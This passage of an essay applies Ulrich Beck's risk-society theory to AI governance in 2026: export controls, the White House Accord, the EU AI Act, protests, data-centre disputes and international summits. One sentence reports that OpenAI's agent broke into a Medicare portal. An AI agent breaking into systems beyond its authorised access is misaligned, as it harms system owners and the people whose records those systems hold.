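Holzer and Sørensen observe that a company can influence a government without bribing anyone, by threatening to move a factory abroad. In this case, the government could threaten the company with export controls. It didn't need to mention them to OpenAI, which had just seen their effect on Anthropic.

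The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that these steps together amount to licensing, although no single one does. The centre is a left-leaning think tank, but it says experts across the political spectrum agree, and a Lawfare analysis in October used the same phrase. The centre accepts that another administration might also have restricted Mythos, but it objects to the secrecy. The government reportedly finished the framework promised in the June order by early August, and in early November it was still refusing to release information about it. The centre warns that under secret rules a president could give one political party early access to a new model, or hold back one company's model while approving one from a competitor that he or his family has invested in. It has no evidence that this has happened, but outsiders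 have no good way to check.

The word "licensing" doesn't quite fit this system. A company that applies for an ordinary licence can usually read the criteria, expect an answer by some date and appeal a refusal. In June, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI could rely on any of these.

### The White House Accord and the AI Act

On 29 September Trump and the companies signed a set of voluntary commitments, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. Audits could still give outsiders their first regular look inside these companies. But Congress didn't vote on the accord, and a later president could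 easily drop it.

The European Union took a more conventional route. The European Parliament passed the AI Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, after heavy lobbying and years of public argument. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers. A provider has a right to be heard before the Commission acts, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or reduce a fine. Companies that build products on a model can file a complaint about its provider, but ordinary users have no such right under this part of the Act.

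The Act also shows how far a parliament can fall behind technology. The Commission's April 2021 proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models. Lawmakers added them later, largely because of ChatGPT, and the Commission could enforce them only three years and eight months after ChatGPT came out. It therefore had no power to fine providers of these models in June, when OpenAI's agent broke into the Medicare portal. To describe this kind of delay, Beck quotes the political scientist Martin Jänicke, who says that today's problems come from yesterday's investments and the inventions of the day before, and that at best they will be met tomorrow with measures that may start to work the day after.

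### The NSA and cryptography

A request in December went beyond releases to research. *The New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their work on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps bank transfers and private messages secret, except for a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found. In a joint statement on 5 December, they did not announce a pause. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, that they had restricted access to the findings, and that they were adding safeguards against people using their models to develop new attacks.

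The agency has made similar requests before. In 1981, after several years of conflict between the NSA and academic cryptographers, a committee of the American Council on Education recommended that researchers voluntarily send their papers to the agency before publication. Some did and others refused. Professors who refused could still publish, but an AI company has more reason to comply because it also wants government contracts and quick approval of its next model. The statement suggests that the companies could still turn down at least part of the latest request, although they may have agreed to more in private.

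The secrecy is reasonable because publishing a weakness before anyone has repaired it would help attackers. But banks and their customers depend on the codes and have no say in how long the companies keep a weakness secret. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued in December for careful disclosure and against slowing the research, since nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay in one country or a few laboratories.

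### Has formal politics regained control?

Formal politics has clearly regained some control, if it includes presidents and government departments. Beck described politicians who arrive late and can only approve what companies have already done, but in June 2026 a government department took two of the world's most capable models off the market within hours. This does not show whether elected legislatures have regained control.

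| Decision | Who took it | A legislature's part |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Restricting Mythos Preview | Anthropic | None |
| Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | None |
| Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Commerce Department | Congress passed the export law in 2018, with other goods in mind |
| Limiting GPT-5.6 at first | OpenAI, at the government's request | None |
| The White House Accord | The president and the companies | None |
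| Power to fine providers and restrict models | European Commission | The European Parliament passed the AI Act |
| Restricting the cryptography findings | Anthropic and OpenAI | None |

State laws, which the table omits, play a small part. California requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks. Of the powers in the table, only the European ones come from legislation written to deal with AI. In the United States, officials and company heads settled most of these questions between themselves, which is better described as bargaining outside legislatures than as formal politics regaining control. Europe comes closer to the second description, but so far mainly in law rather than in practice, since the Commission hasn't yet used its new powers to fine a frontier developer.

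The best argument for the American approach is speed. Commerce acted three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, and no parliament could have done that. The president is also elected, unlike Amodei and Altman. But Commerce could have acted just as quickly and still published its reasons once it had lifted the controls, leaving out technical details that would help attackers. Voters can hardly hold a president to account for an agreement whose terms they don't know.

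For AI in the United States, subpolitics ends roughly at matters of national security, which partly answers Beck's question about its limits. Officials intervened over hacking, foreign access and cryptography. Apart from a few state laws, they left most decisions about companion apps, a model's values and the replacement of junior staff to the companies. A danger is therefore much more likely to get federal attention if someone can describe it as a foreign threat.

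### Anthropic's draft bill

Companies also try to shape the laws that would bind them. On 16 October Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Outside evaluators who test models would need no licence, and the bill would override some state laws. According to The Next Web, safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough".

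In an essay published days before the Commerce Department's letter, Amodei had written that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessment found "unacceptable risks". He had also asked for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The draft was a retreat from the first request, because an imminent catastrophe is much harder to prove than an unacceptable risk. It served the second by involving a court, which Anthropic had good reason to want after June. If the draft's process had been the government's only way to stop Fable 5, the government would have had to prove its case to a judge.

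Beck reports a common complaint that interest groups prepare decisions that politicians then defend as their own. Anthropic's draft bill looks like an example, but a bill gives opponents more chances to contest it than a company's decision to release a model does. A member of Congress has to introduce it, both houses have to pass it, and anyone can criticize the text once it is public. Anthropic promised changes the same month the draft leaked.

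The companies' influence on the executive order was harder to see. Nobody has published what Sacks and the technology leaders said to Trump in May, but the order he signed afterwards gave the government 60 fewer days with each new model.

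## Can people outside government and the companies change the course of AI?

Some technology leaders reportedly phoned the president about AI in May 2026. People without that access have used open letters, protests, boycotts and objections at planning meetings. These efforts have changed some decisions, such as a military contract and where a company could build, but have had little visible effect on how fast the AI companies develop new models.

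Beck had high hopes for such methods. In his 2006 lecture he borrows from the philosopher John Dewey, who argued in 1927 that politics is more about the consequences of actions than the actions themselves. People who had no part in a decision become a public when they see how it may affect them and start arguing about it. Companies therefore meet resistance before they have built anything. Beck says no power plant goes up any more without protests from the neighbours. He calls this "an involuntary democratization", because outsiders gain a voice in decisions that companies expected to make alone.

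### The Brent Spar boycott

Beck's model case was the Brent Spar, a disused oil installation that Shell was about to sink in the Atlantic in 1995 with the British government's approval. Greenpeace activists occupied it, and television showed Shell's boats turning water cannon on them. According to European Sources Online, Greenpeace aimed its campaign at Germany, Denmark and the Netherlands, where consumers cared especially about the environment. Hacke (2023) thinks a simple moral argument mattered more than the science. Households had to sort their rubbish, so it seemed wrong that an oil company could dump a whole installation in the sea.

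German drivers boycotted Shell for ten days. Times Higher Education reports that sales at the company's 1,700 German filling stations fell by 10–20%, and that Shell's German and Dutch companies quarrelled with Shell UK. According to DW, the German chancellor, Helmut Kohl, opposed sinking the Spar, and support for the boycott crossed party lines. On 20 June Shell announced that it would dispose of the Spar on land. Crawshaw and Rentoul report in *Germans delighted that their protests paid off* that Angela Merkel, then Germany's environment minister, said the protests had worked.

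Several things helped the boycott. The Spar was huge, television crews could film it, and it belonged to one company, whose name was on filling stations all over Germany. Drivers could join in by stopping at another station, usually for about the same price. The demand was also modest. Shell had to pay for a more expensive disposal, but it could keep pumping oil and drivers could keep burning petrol.

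According to Holzer and Sørensen, Beck saw the Brent Spar case as a sign that a global public was forming, but also as a symbol of people's bad conscience, in a contest that the media largely shaped. Shell complained, with some justification, that the Spar's symbolic importance had far outgrown its effect on the environment, in a statement quoted in Blue and Green Tomorrow's *On this day in 1995 Shell U-turns on Brent Spar rig disposal*. But Greenpeace kept its improved reputation even after apologizing for overestimating the oil on board, according to *Fantasy Themes and Rhetorical Visions in the Brent Spar Crisis* (1998). Hacke reports that members of the public damaged fifty German filling stations during the campaign, two of them with firebombs. The campaign also helped bring about a general rule in 1998, when the governments around the north-east Atlantic banned the dumping of most disused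 steel platforms.

In an interview quoted in Ludvigsen's *Towards a Beckian approach to social movements*, Beck traces the power of multinational companies to their ability to refuse, for example by not investing in a country. Movements can gain power over companies in the same way, by organizing a refusal. This helps compare the methods people have tried on AI, because an AI company needs staff, customers and land, which people can withhold, but doesn't need their signatures on open letters.

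### Open letters

The 2023 pause letter gave its signers no means of enforcing a pause. Tran argues in an opinion piece, *The Age of AI Anxiety* (2025), that governments responded with summits, statements and frameworks but little that anyone could enforce. Still, the letter probably made AI safety a more respectable subject. Britain held the first international summit on AI safety that November and founded the body that is now UK AISI, though ChatGPT and GPT-4 had also alarmed ministers.

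In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind that letter, published a much shorter statement. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and "strong public buy-in". The second condition would in effect let the public refuse superintelligence even if scientists considered it safe.

More than 100,000 people signed the statement. They included Hinton and Bengio, but also Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. This mixture fits Beck's claim, quoted by Mythen, that subpolitics in a world society typically works through ad hoc "coalitions of opposites". The statement did not change the companies' plans. A bill to ban superintelligence reached Congress within a year but has not become law.

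### Employees

AI companies compete fiercely for researchers, so their staff can influence them more than most people can, by refusing to do the work. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against the company's work on Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and promised not to build AI for weapons.

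The protest changed Google for several years, until the company dropped its promise about weapons in February 2025. It failed to keep AI out of targeting. Palantir took over the work, and eight years after the protest the American military was using Maven to choose targets in Iran.

A single employee has also made a difference. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, the company asked him to sign an agreement never to criticize it, and staff who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although the shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth. After journalists reported on the agreements that May, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's shares and released former staff from the promise. The open letter about secrecy at AI companies followed within weeks, and California's SB 53 now legally protects some whistleblowers.

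The most powerful employee protest so far was in support of a chief executive, Sam Altman of OpenAI. In November 2023 the company's board dismissed him, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of its roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. Under OpenAI's rules at the time, the board's duty was to humanity, not to investors. The employees were about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, so they had good reason to want it to carry on as before. Staff can therefore overrule the people in charge of an AI company, but they won't necessarily do so in the public's interest.

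### Marches and boycotts

Street protests about AI have been small. In June 2025 about 60 people gathered outside Google DeepMind's London office and accused Google of breaking a promise to governments by releasing a model without a proper safety report. PauseAI, the campaign group behind the protest, then persuaded about 60 British parliamentarians to sign a letter making the same accusation. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments. This was a good result for such a small protest, but it depended on the politicians.

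The closest parallel to the Brent Spar boycott came in early 2026. On 27 February, within hours of Hegseth's move against Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. Critics feared that it would permit the mass surveillance Anthropic had refused to support, and a campaign called QuitGPT urged people to cancel ChatGPT. According to the analytics firm Sensor Tower, almost four times as many Americans deleted the app on 28 February as on the day before. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store.

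Within days Altman admitted that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and OpenAI added a clause against intentionally using its systems for domestic surveillance of Americans. Some of OpenAI's own staff had also objected, so the change can't be credited to the boycott alone. The boycott had most of the advantages that helped Greenpeace, including a well-known brand as its target, a substitute that took a minute to install, and a demand the company could meet without giving up its business. Most ChatGPT users pay nothing, so OpenAI lost little money when they left, though some did move to a competitor.

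### Data centres

Local opposition to data centres has probably cost the AI industry more than any other kind of protest. Neighbours object to the noise, the demand for water, the loss of farmland and the prospect of higher electricity bills. They can also press for a project to be refused, because developers usually need permission to build.

Data Center Watch, a project of the security firm 10a Labs, estimated that opposition had blocked $18 billion of American data center projects and delayed another $46 billion by March 2025. It estimated that a further $98 billion was blocked or delayed in the next three months. Heatmap Pro, a research service, counted at least 25 projects cancelled after local opposition in 2025, four times as many as in 2024. The dollar figures are rough because they use the announced value of each project, and a project can be delayed for several reasons at once.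 The count of cancellations is more reliable, but a cancellation does not necessarily reduce the total capacity that gets built.

In August 2025, the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously refused to annex the site of a large data centre called Project Blue. Annexation would have given the data centre city water. The developer changed the design to use less water and carried on outside the city limits. That October, Microsoft gave up a site in Caledonia, Wisconsin, and said it would look for another nearby.

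Even when protesters only push a data centre to another site, they can change the terms on which companies build. In January 2026 Microsoft promised to pay enough for electricity that its data centres would not raise other people's bills, and to stop asking towns for reductions in property tax. These promises addressed two of the neighbours' complaints, but did nothing for people who oppose data centres because they fear what AI will become. A company could easily split the two groups this way, because residents who mainly object to higher bills have no reason to keep fighting once the company covers the cost.

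Tran compares the money going into data centres and power grids with the nineteenth-century American railway boom. Investment on that scale can absorb many cancelled sites. Delays may still slow development a little by making computing scarcer and more expensive, but nobody has measured by how much.

### Opinion polls and the midterms

The people who protest are a tiny part of a worried public. In an AP-NORC poll of American adults published in October 2026, 64% said AI was developing too fast, including majorities of both parties, and 8% said too slowly. A Quinnipiac poll in September found that 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Our World in Data compared five surveys and found that in each one, more people were negative than positive about AI.

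Quinnipiac's 73% combines people who are "somewhat" concerned with those who are very concerned, and being concerned about a possibility is different from expecting it. Neither question measures what people would give up to slow AI down, or whether they would base their vote on it.

The midterm elections of November 2026 were a better test. Candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots, and electricity bills, and the Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda and to lead to hearings and subpoenas. The publication Transformer, in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, says AI didn't seem to decide how people voted, except in some local races and ballot measures, but strong legislation is now much more likely.

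These judgements differ more in emphasis than in substance. An issue can reach the top of a legislature's agenda without having decided an election, because politicians respond to issues they think may lose them the next one. But if Transformer is right, a member of Congress who ignores AI has had little to fear so far, and any law would still need Trump's signature.

Congress had already responded to pressure once. In 2025 Republican leaders tried to bar states from regulating AI for ten years, and the Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1. Tran credits an "unlikely coalition" of people who fear catastrophe and people who care more about bias, fraud and corporate power, with help from Bannon. This account leaves out conventional politicians, although 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general had also opposed the measure. The coalition only had to agree to oppose the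 measure, which is much easier than agreeing on a law. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order telling the justice department to challenge state AI laws in court.

### Concern without organizations

The 11,500 film and television writers who went on strike in 2023 won more control over AI than most protesters have. After 148 days, the studios agreed not to make writers use AI and not to treat its output as a writer's work. The writers had a union that could stop production and win an enforceable contract, though they were hardly more worried about AI than other people whose jobs it threatened.

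The football supporters whom Ludvigsen studied also had organizations before they took up surveillance. Fans across Europe have opposed it for about four decades, from identity cards in the 1980s to facial recognition today. When police used facial recognition at the 2017 Champions League final in Cardiff, the system reportedly misidentified some 2,000 people. Football Supporters Europe, a network founded in 2008, later joined a coalition of 53 groups that asked the European Parliament to protect the public from such systems. Ludvigsen doesn't claim that the fans often reversed a policy, and the paper relies mostly on the organizations' own statements. But Ludvigsen does show that there is no single movement against surveillance, and that most of the opposition comes from groups that exist for other reasons. Opposition to AI is similar, with unions, parents, artists and residents' associations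 each fighting over their own part of it.

In *Direct social action beyond party politics*, Butzlaff and Deflorian (2021) compare Germany's labour movement of the 1920s and its new social movements of the 1970s with today's food cooperatives, repair cafés and similar projects, which avoid political parties. The older movements tried both to change daily life and to win seats in parliament. The newer ones mostly want members to experience a better way of living straight away, and Butzlaff and Deflorian worry that this may leave society less able to sustain a long struggle.

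The German campaign against nuclear power shows how much a long struggle can require. Protesters occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl in 1975, and some of the movement helped to found the Green party in 1980. The Greens entered the national government in 1998 and negotiated an end to nuclear power, and the last reactors closed in 2023, 48 years after the occupation. People who delete an app over a weekend don't create an organization that could sustain a campaign for that long. This concern applies less to groups such as PauseAI, which lobby politicians continuously, though they are still very small.

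### Who gets to refuse?

Beck's "involuntary democratization" isn't very democratic in one respect, because people don't have equal power to refuse. British voters had elected the government that approved the sinking of the Brent Spar, and German drivers overturned its decision with a petrol boycott that Germans without cars couldn't join. Beck partly admits this in a chapter reprinted in Pednekar-Magal's *International Communication* (2010), where he says world society gives new power to actors with "no democratic legitimation".

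Mythen adds that taking part requires time and money, and that the environmentally concerned public Beck describes doesn't represent everyone. Disputes over data centres support this. In Memphis, residents of mostly Black neighbourhoods objected to the gas turbines powering a data centre owned by Musk's AI company, xAI, but the county approved 15 of the turbines in July 2025. If wealthier towns can hire lawyers and keep data centres out, more will be built in neighbourhoods like these.

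Companies can use the same methods as their critics, usually with more money. Leading the Future, a political campaign group that opposes strict AI laws, started in 2025 with more than $100 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour stronger safety rules. Transformer reports that the industry's groups did poorly in the midterms and the pro-safety groups did well, which suggests that money alone doesn't decide these elections. But voters who saw an advertisement for AI safety could easily have missed that an AI company helped pay for it.

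Protest is still legitimate. Few people had an equal say in the companies' decisions, and a boycott at least lets some outsiders object. The problem arises when a movement claims, as companies also do, to speak for a public that nobody has consulted.

### What would another Brent Spar look like?

Some features of frontier AI would help a boycott. A handful of well-known companies make the leading models, their data centres are large and easy to film, and customers can cancel a subscription in a few minutes. The companies also depend on a small number of researchers who could find other work quickly.

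But people often use a model without knowing whose it is, because other companies build it into their own products. Mythen describes a similar difficulty with genetically modified food in the 1990s, when the American company Monsanto mixed modified soya with ordinary soya so that shoppers couldn't tell them apart. British shoppers got their way mainly because supermarkets removed modified ingredients from their own brands. Somebody who has to use Claude or ChatGPT at work can't boycott it alone, but large employers, universities and government departments would be the equivalent of the supermarkets, because they choose a model for thousands of people at once.

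What protesters demand matters even more than how they protest. A company can remove a clause about surveillance, publish a safety report or build somewhere else, and still develop its next model on time. Protesters have won such concessions and will probably win more. But to meet a demand to stop developing more capable models, a company would have to give up its main business while its competitors continue. German drivers who left Shell could buy petrol from a competitor that wasn't sinking a platform, but a customer who leaves OpenAI because it is moving too fast will probably end up with a company moving just as fast.

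## Does a danger shared by everyone unite people and states?

A customer who switches from one AI company to another that is moving just as fast still needs a rule that binds both companies. If the second company is abroad, two governments have to agree on that rule. Beck thought modern dangers would push states to cooperate because none could handle them alone. He also argued that these dangers cut across class and eventually harm even the people who cause them. So far, though, most AI harms have fallen unequally, and the two countries with the most advanced AI have competed more than they have cooperated.

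### The boomerang effect

In 1986 Beck summed up the argument about class with the slogan "poverty is hierarchic, smog is democratic". Rich people can move away from a slum, but they breathe the same air as everyone else. The people who profit from a hazard also suffer from it sooner or later, which he called the boomerang effect. For example, West German farmers increased their use of artificial fertilizer from 143 kilograms per hectare in 1951 to 378 in 1983. Their grain yields only doubled, and intensive farming wore out the soil they depended on. Rich countries sold pesticides abroad and got them back in fruit, cocoa beans and tea. The harm could also be financial, as when the owner of a dying forest keeps the land but can't sell it for much.

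In the same chapter, Beck acknowledged that wealth collects at the top of society and risks at the bottom, and that companies move their most hazardous plants to poor countries. But he expected the hazards to grow until even the rich could not escape them. The Bhopal disaster in India, one of his own examples, suggests that this can take a long time. In December 1984, gas from a pesticide plant there killed thousands of people living nearby. The plant's American parent company, Union Carbide, paid $470 million in 1989. Its chairman left India on bail, never stood trial, and died in Florida at 92.

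By 2009 Beck was calling climate change both hierarchical and democratic. This is true, but it isn't very useful until someone specifies which harms fall mainly on the poor and which fall on everyone. If an AI system that nobody could control killed everyone, wealth would make no difference. Altman told *The New Yorker* in 2016 that he kept guns, gold, antibiotics and gas masks, and had land he could fly to in an emergency. In 2023 he said that none of this would help if advanced AI went wrong.

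A disease designed with AI's help would probably reach every country but harm some more than others. At the end of 2021, about three-quarters of people in rich countries had received a COVID-19 vaccine, compared with fewer than one in ten in the poorest. The harm from fraud, lost jobs and pollution is spread even less equally, and it seldom falls on the people who build the models.

Beck noted that nuclear war, the most democratic danger of his day, would destroy the aggressor too, but that this effect would appear only after the war had happened, when nobody would be left to learn from it. The farmers could watch their soil getting worse and change their methods, but AI companies won't see a partial extinction first. They do face a financial boomerang effect. Anthropic couldn't sell its two best models for almost three weeks in June 2026, but only because the Commerce Department stopped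 it.

### Turbines in Memphis

The xAI data centre in Memphis is a fair test of Beck's slogan because its gas turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which help form smog. In spring 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, which represents opponents of the project, published aerial photographs showing 35 turbines. It estimated that they could emit 1,200 to 2,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, probably more than any other industrial site in the city. Researchers at the University of Tennessee found that peak nitrogen dioxide levels near the site had risen by 79% since it opened. The nearest residents include those of Boxtown, a mostly Black neighbourhood founded by freed slaves.

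The evidence is mixed. The city tested the air at three places that June and found no dangerous level of any of the ten pollutants it measured, but it didn't measure ozone, the main ingredient of summer smog. The permit the county granted in July limits the 15 approved turbines to 87 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, but by then xAI had been running turbines without a permit for about a year.

The peaks may also rise much more than the average. Beck distrusted averages for this reason. He wrote that if one man eats two apples and another eats none, they have eaten one each on average. Averaged over everyone who uses xAI's chatbot, the pollution from the turbines in Memphis would be negligible, but hardly any of those users live near them.

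### Buying distance from a risk

Mythen (2005), in *From 'Goods' to 'Bads'?*, argues that the boomerang effect, in which risks come back to harm the people who produced them, is rare because rich people can usually pay to avoid the harm. When Hurricane Katrina hit New Orleans in 2005, many poor residents, most of them African American, had no transport out of the city. Beck used the same hurricane to argue that a disaster can make people aware of social problems, since television showed Americans poverty they had ignored. Both were right, but the coverage came too late to help residents escape.

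Mythen also complains that Beck treats the worst imaginable accidents as typical of all risks. Unemployment, for example, is a danger that economic change produces, but it is also an old-fashioned shortage of work and money. A graduate who can't find a first job because of AI faces both. This is still a matter of class even if it is called a "risk", because a graduate with rich parents can afford to wait.

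The sociologist Dean Curran accepts that criticism and revises the theory to address it. In *Risk society and the distribution of bads* (2013), he argues that class matters more as risks grow. Beck missed this because he was thinking of catastrophes that hit everyone, while most harms come in degrees. Suppose that living near a factory gives each resident a 1% chance a year of serious illness. If a rich family moves away and a poor one stays, their risks differ by one percentage point. If the factory then doubles its pollution and the risk doubles too, the gap grows to two points, although neither family's income has changed. Relative wealth determines who escapes the risk, because clean neighbourhoods are limited and the richer family can outbid the poorer one.

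Later, *Risk Mismatches and Inequalities* (Curran, 2021) compared each group's share of the gains from a risky activity with its share of the damage. A group with a larger share of the gains than of the damage has what Curran calls an advantageous risk mismatch. In Canada in 2011, mining, oil and gas employed 1.1% of workers but 7.1% of those in the top 1% of incomes, up from 2.5% twenty years earlier. The damage from climate change falls on people all over the world. Curran admits that nobody can yet sort a population into "risk-classes" this way, partly because pollution, debt and other dangers have no common unit of measurement.

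Beck (2013), in *Why ‘class’ is too soft a category to capture the explosiveness*, replied that Curran had looked only at what individuals face and neglected dangers to whole systems. Beck had also changed his position since 1986, when he said that risk positions were not class positions. He now said that "class" was too weak a word for the inequality.

Curran's account fits most AI harms better than Beck's. Someone with savings can retrain after losing a job, and a large bank can hire staff to deal with AI-assisted fraud. But protection depends on more than money. In April 2026, only organizations that Anthropic had selected could use Mythos Preview to repair their software. Beck's account is also partly right about the school in Minab, where the country the children lived in mattered most.

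### A risk to some and a danger to others

The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann distinguished between risk and danger in a way that helps explain why people who face the same catastrophe may not feel united by it. He called a possible loss a *risk* for the people whose decision might cause it, and a *danger* for those who had no part in the decision and to whom the loss comes from outside, like the weather.

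Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues (2025), in *Healthy distrust in AI systems*, explain the difference between risk and danger with the example of sailors crossing the Atlantic in the sixteenth century. A free sailor who knows about pirates takes the risk of capture, while a slave forced aboard is in danger of it, even though the pirates are equally likely to catch either. Knowledge and technology can turn dangers into risks. Once umbrellas are easy to buy, anyone who goes out without one risks getting wet. Similarly, a company that uses AI to make decisions takes a risk, while the people it makes decisions about face a danger. Paaßen and colleagues conclude that it makes little sense to ask those people for trust, since they have nothing to decide.

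The two groups may even disagree about what happened. Iguchi's *Risk Sociology and the Fukushima Nuclear Disaster* uses Luhmann's distinction to analyse disputes over who or what was responsible for the 2011 accident. The plant's operator said it could not have expected a tsunami of that size, which made the tsunami a danger from outside. A commission of the Japanese parliament called the accident man-made because the operator and its regulators had failed to prepare.

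Luhmann's distinction doesn't show who is right, and it doesn't favour caution, because refusing a technology is also a decision. Paaßen and colleagues give the example of Germany, which took the risk of depending on other energy sources when it gave up nuclear power. A government that halted AI development would take the risk that another country would continue.

The distinction also helps explain relations between states. Officials in Washington see American AI as a risk that they can limit and that brings benefits, and Chinese AI as a danger from abroad. Officials in Beijing can see it the other way round. Both governments may therefore sincerely fear AI without fearing the same thing. For a country with no frontier developer, American and Chinese AI are both dangers.

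### From Bletchley to New Delhi

In the 1986 book Beck wrote that the life of a blade of grass in the Bavarian Forest had come to depend on international agreements. He thought that shared hazards created "communities of danger" which only the United Nations could ultimately encompass. In 2009 he developed this idea into what he called cosmopolitan realpolitik, arguing that governments would cooperate out of national interest because acting alone costs more and is more likely to fail.

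The first AI summit looked like a good start to cooperation between states. Britain invited both China and the United States to Bletchley Park in November 2023, and both signed a declaration that the most capable models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The summit also led to the first international scientific report on AI safety, led by Bengio. Three more summits have followed.

| Summit | Signed the main government statement | United States | China |
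| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Signed | Did not sign |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries | Refused | Signed |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries | Signed | Signed |

The number of signatures has roughly tripled, partly because signatories commit to so little. The New Delhi declaration contains only voluntary measures. The Seoul summit probably achieved the most in practice, because 16 companies, including one from China, promised to publish safety frameworks. The name changed from the AI Safety Summit at the first meeting to the AI Action Summit in Paris and the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi.

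A shared danger doesn't unite people who have more urgent things to worry about. At New Delhi, India and many other countries wanted access to AI at least as much as protection from it. Beck described something similar in the 1980s, when he wrote that a chemical factory in a poor country stood for an end to hunger, and that people who could see hunger but not poison naturally chose to fight hunger. Mythen thinks worrying about high technology may look decadent to people without clean water.

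The United Nations has built something closer to what Beck hoped for. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts on AI and a regular dialogue between governments, which is planned to meet first in Geneva in July 2026. The panel is supposed to summarize the evidence each year without telling governments what to do. It does not cover military AI, where the rivalry is probably fiercest. When the Assembly appointed the members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour and the United States and Paraguay voted against. The same month Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation in New Delhi, said that the Trump administration totally rejected global governance of AI.

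American and Chinese officials also held bilateral talks on AI risk in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American restrictions, and the two sides issued no joint statement. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Although this was an easy promise to make and compliance is hard to check, it shows that the two countries can agree on a narrow point. Chinese and Western researchers, including Bengio and Hinton, have gone further at meetings in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai, calling for limits on developers everywhere, such as not letting an AI copy or improve itself without human approval.

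### Export controls and the race

While these talks went on, both governments were restricting what the other could buy. In October 2022 the United States stopped most sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. China responded the following year with export controls on gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers need.

American policy hasn't been consistent. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, one of its more powerful chips, if the US government received 25% of the proceeds. That payment would not reduce any danger from China having the chips.

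In October 2026, China went beyond controls on materials and proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft would cover companies that deploy a restricted model overseas, but not foreigners who use one through a website or an app. Technology that is already public would be exempt. The American order of June 2026, by contrast, cut off foreigners who used Anthropic's models over the internet. China's commerce ministry says that most AI technology will stay freely exportable and that one aim is to prevent misuse. That may be true, but the controls would also help China keep its best work from competitors.

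Both governments also talk openly about winning. China announced in 2017 that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030, and in July 2025 the White House called its AI plan *Winning the Race*. China has since proposed a world organization for AI cooperation, which would presumably give it more influence over the rules. Like the companies, each government can argue that slowing down alone would only let the other get ahead.

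In the 2006 lecture, Beck compares a state that tackles global risks alone to a drunk who has lost his wallet in the dark and looks for it under a street lamp because the light is there. Controls on chips are a little like this, because customs officers can find and count chips, but Kaplan's figures suggest that a model can be among the most capable with less computing than outsiders had assumed.

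Beck's main premise, that no nation can solve its problems alone, also fits AI less well than climate change. Greenhouse gases come from every country, so even the largest emitters need the others to act. The most capable AI models come from a few companies in the United States, and Chinese models are some months behind. These two governments could therefore achieve most of what a worldwide agreement would, while the other 190 or so could do very little without them. So although the danger may be global, a vote of 117 to 2 changed nothing at the companies building the models.

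### Does cooperation need a catastrophe?

Beck's most hopeful examples of cooperation all followed disasters. He says in the lecture that two earthquakes reconciled Greece and Turkey in 1999, and that the tsunami of December 2004 brought peace to Aceh, Indonesia, where separatists had fought the government for decades.

The examples are weaker than he suggests. The Greek and Turkish foreign ministers had begun to improve relations some months before the earthquakes, and the two countries still disagree about Cyprus and the Aegean. The tsunami also hit Sri Lanka during a shaky truce, and by 2006 its civil war had resumed. An earthquake is also an external risk in Giddens's sense. Neither government had caused it or stood to gain from the next one, which makes sympathy much easier.

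Chernobyl is a better comparison with AI. The Soviet Union said nothing until workers at a Swedish power station detected the fallout. Five months later, governments adopted a convention that requires countries to warn others of nuclear accidents that could affect them. During the COVID-19 pandemic, by contrast, countries closed their borders and competed for vaccines. The World Health Organization's members didn't adopt a pandemic agreement until May 2025, when the United States was already leaving the organization.

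States can sometimes unite without a catastrophe. Governments agreed to cut CFCs two years after scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, before the worst effects on human health could appear. Agreement was easier because a few companies made most of the CFCs, those companies could develop substitutes, and giving up CFCs would not weaken any country's army. Frontier AI has only the first of these advantages, since a few companies develop most of it.

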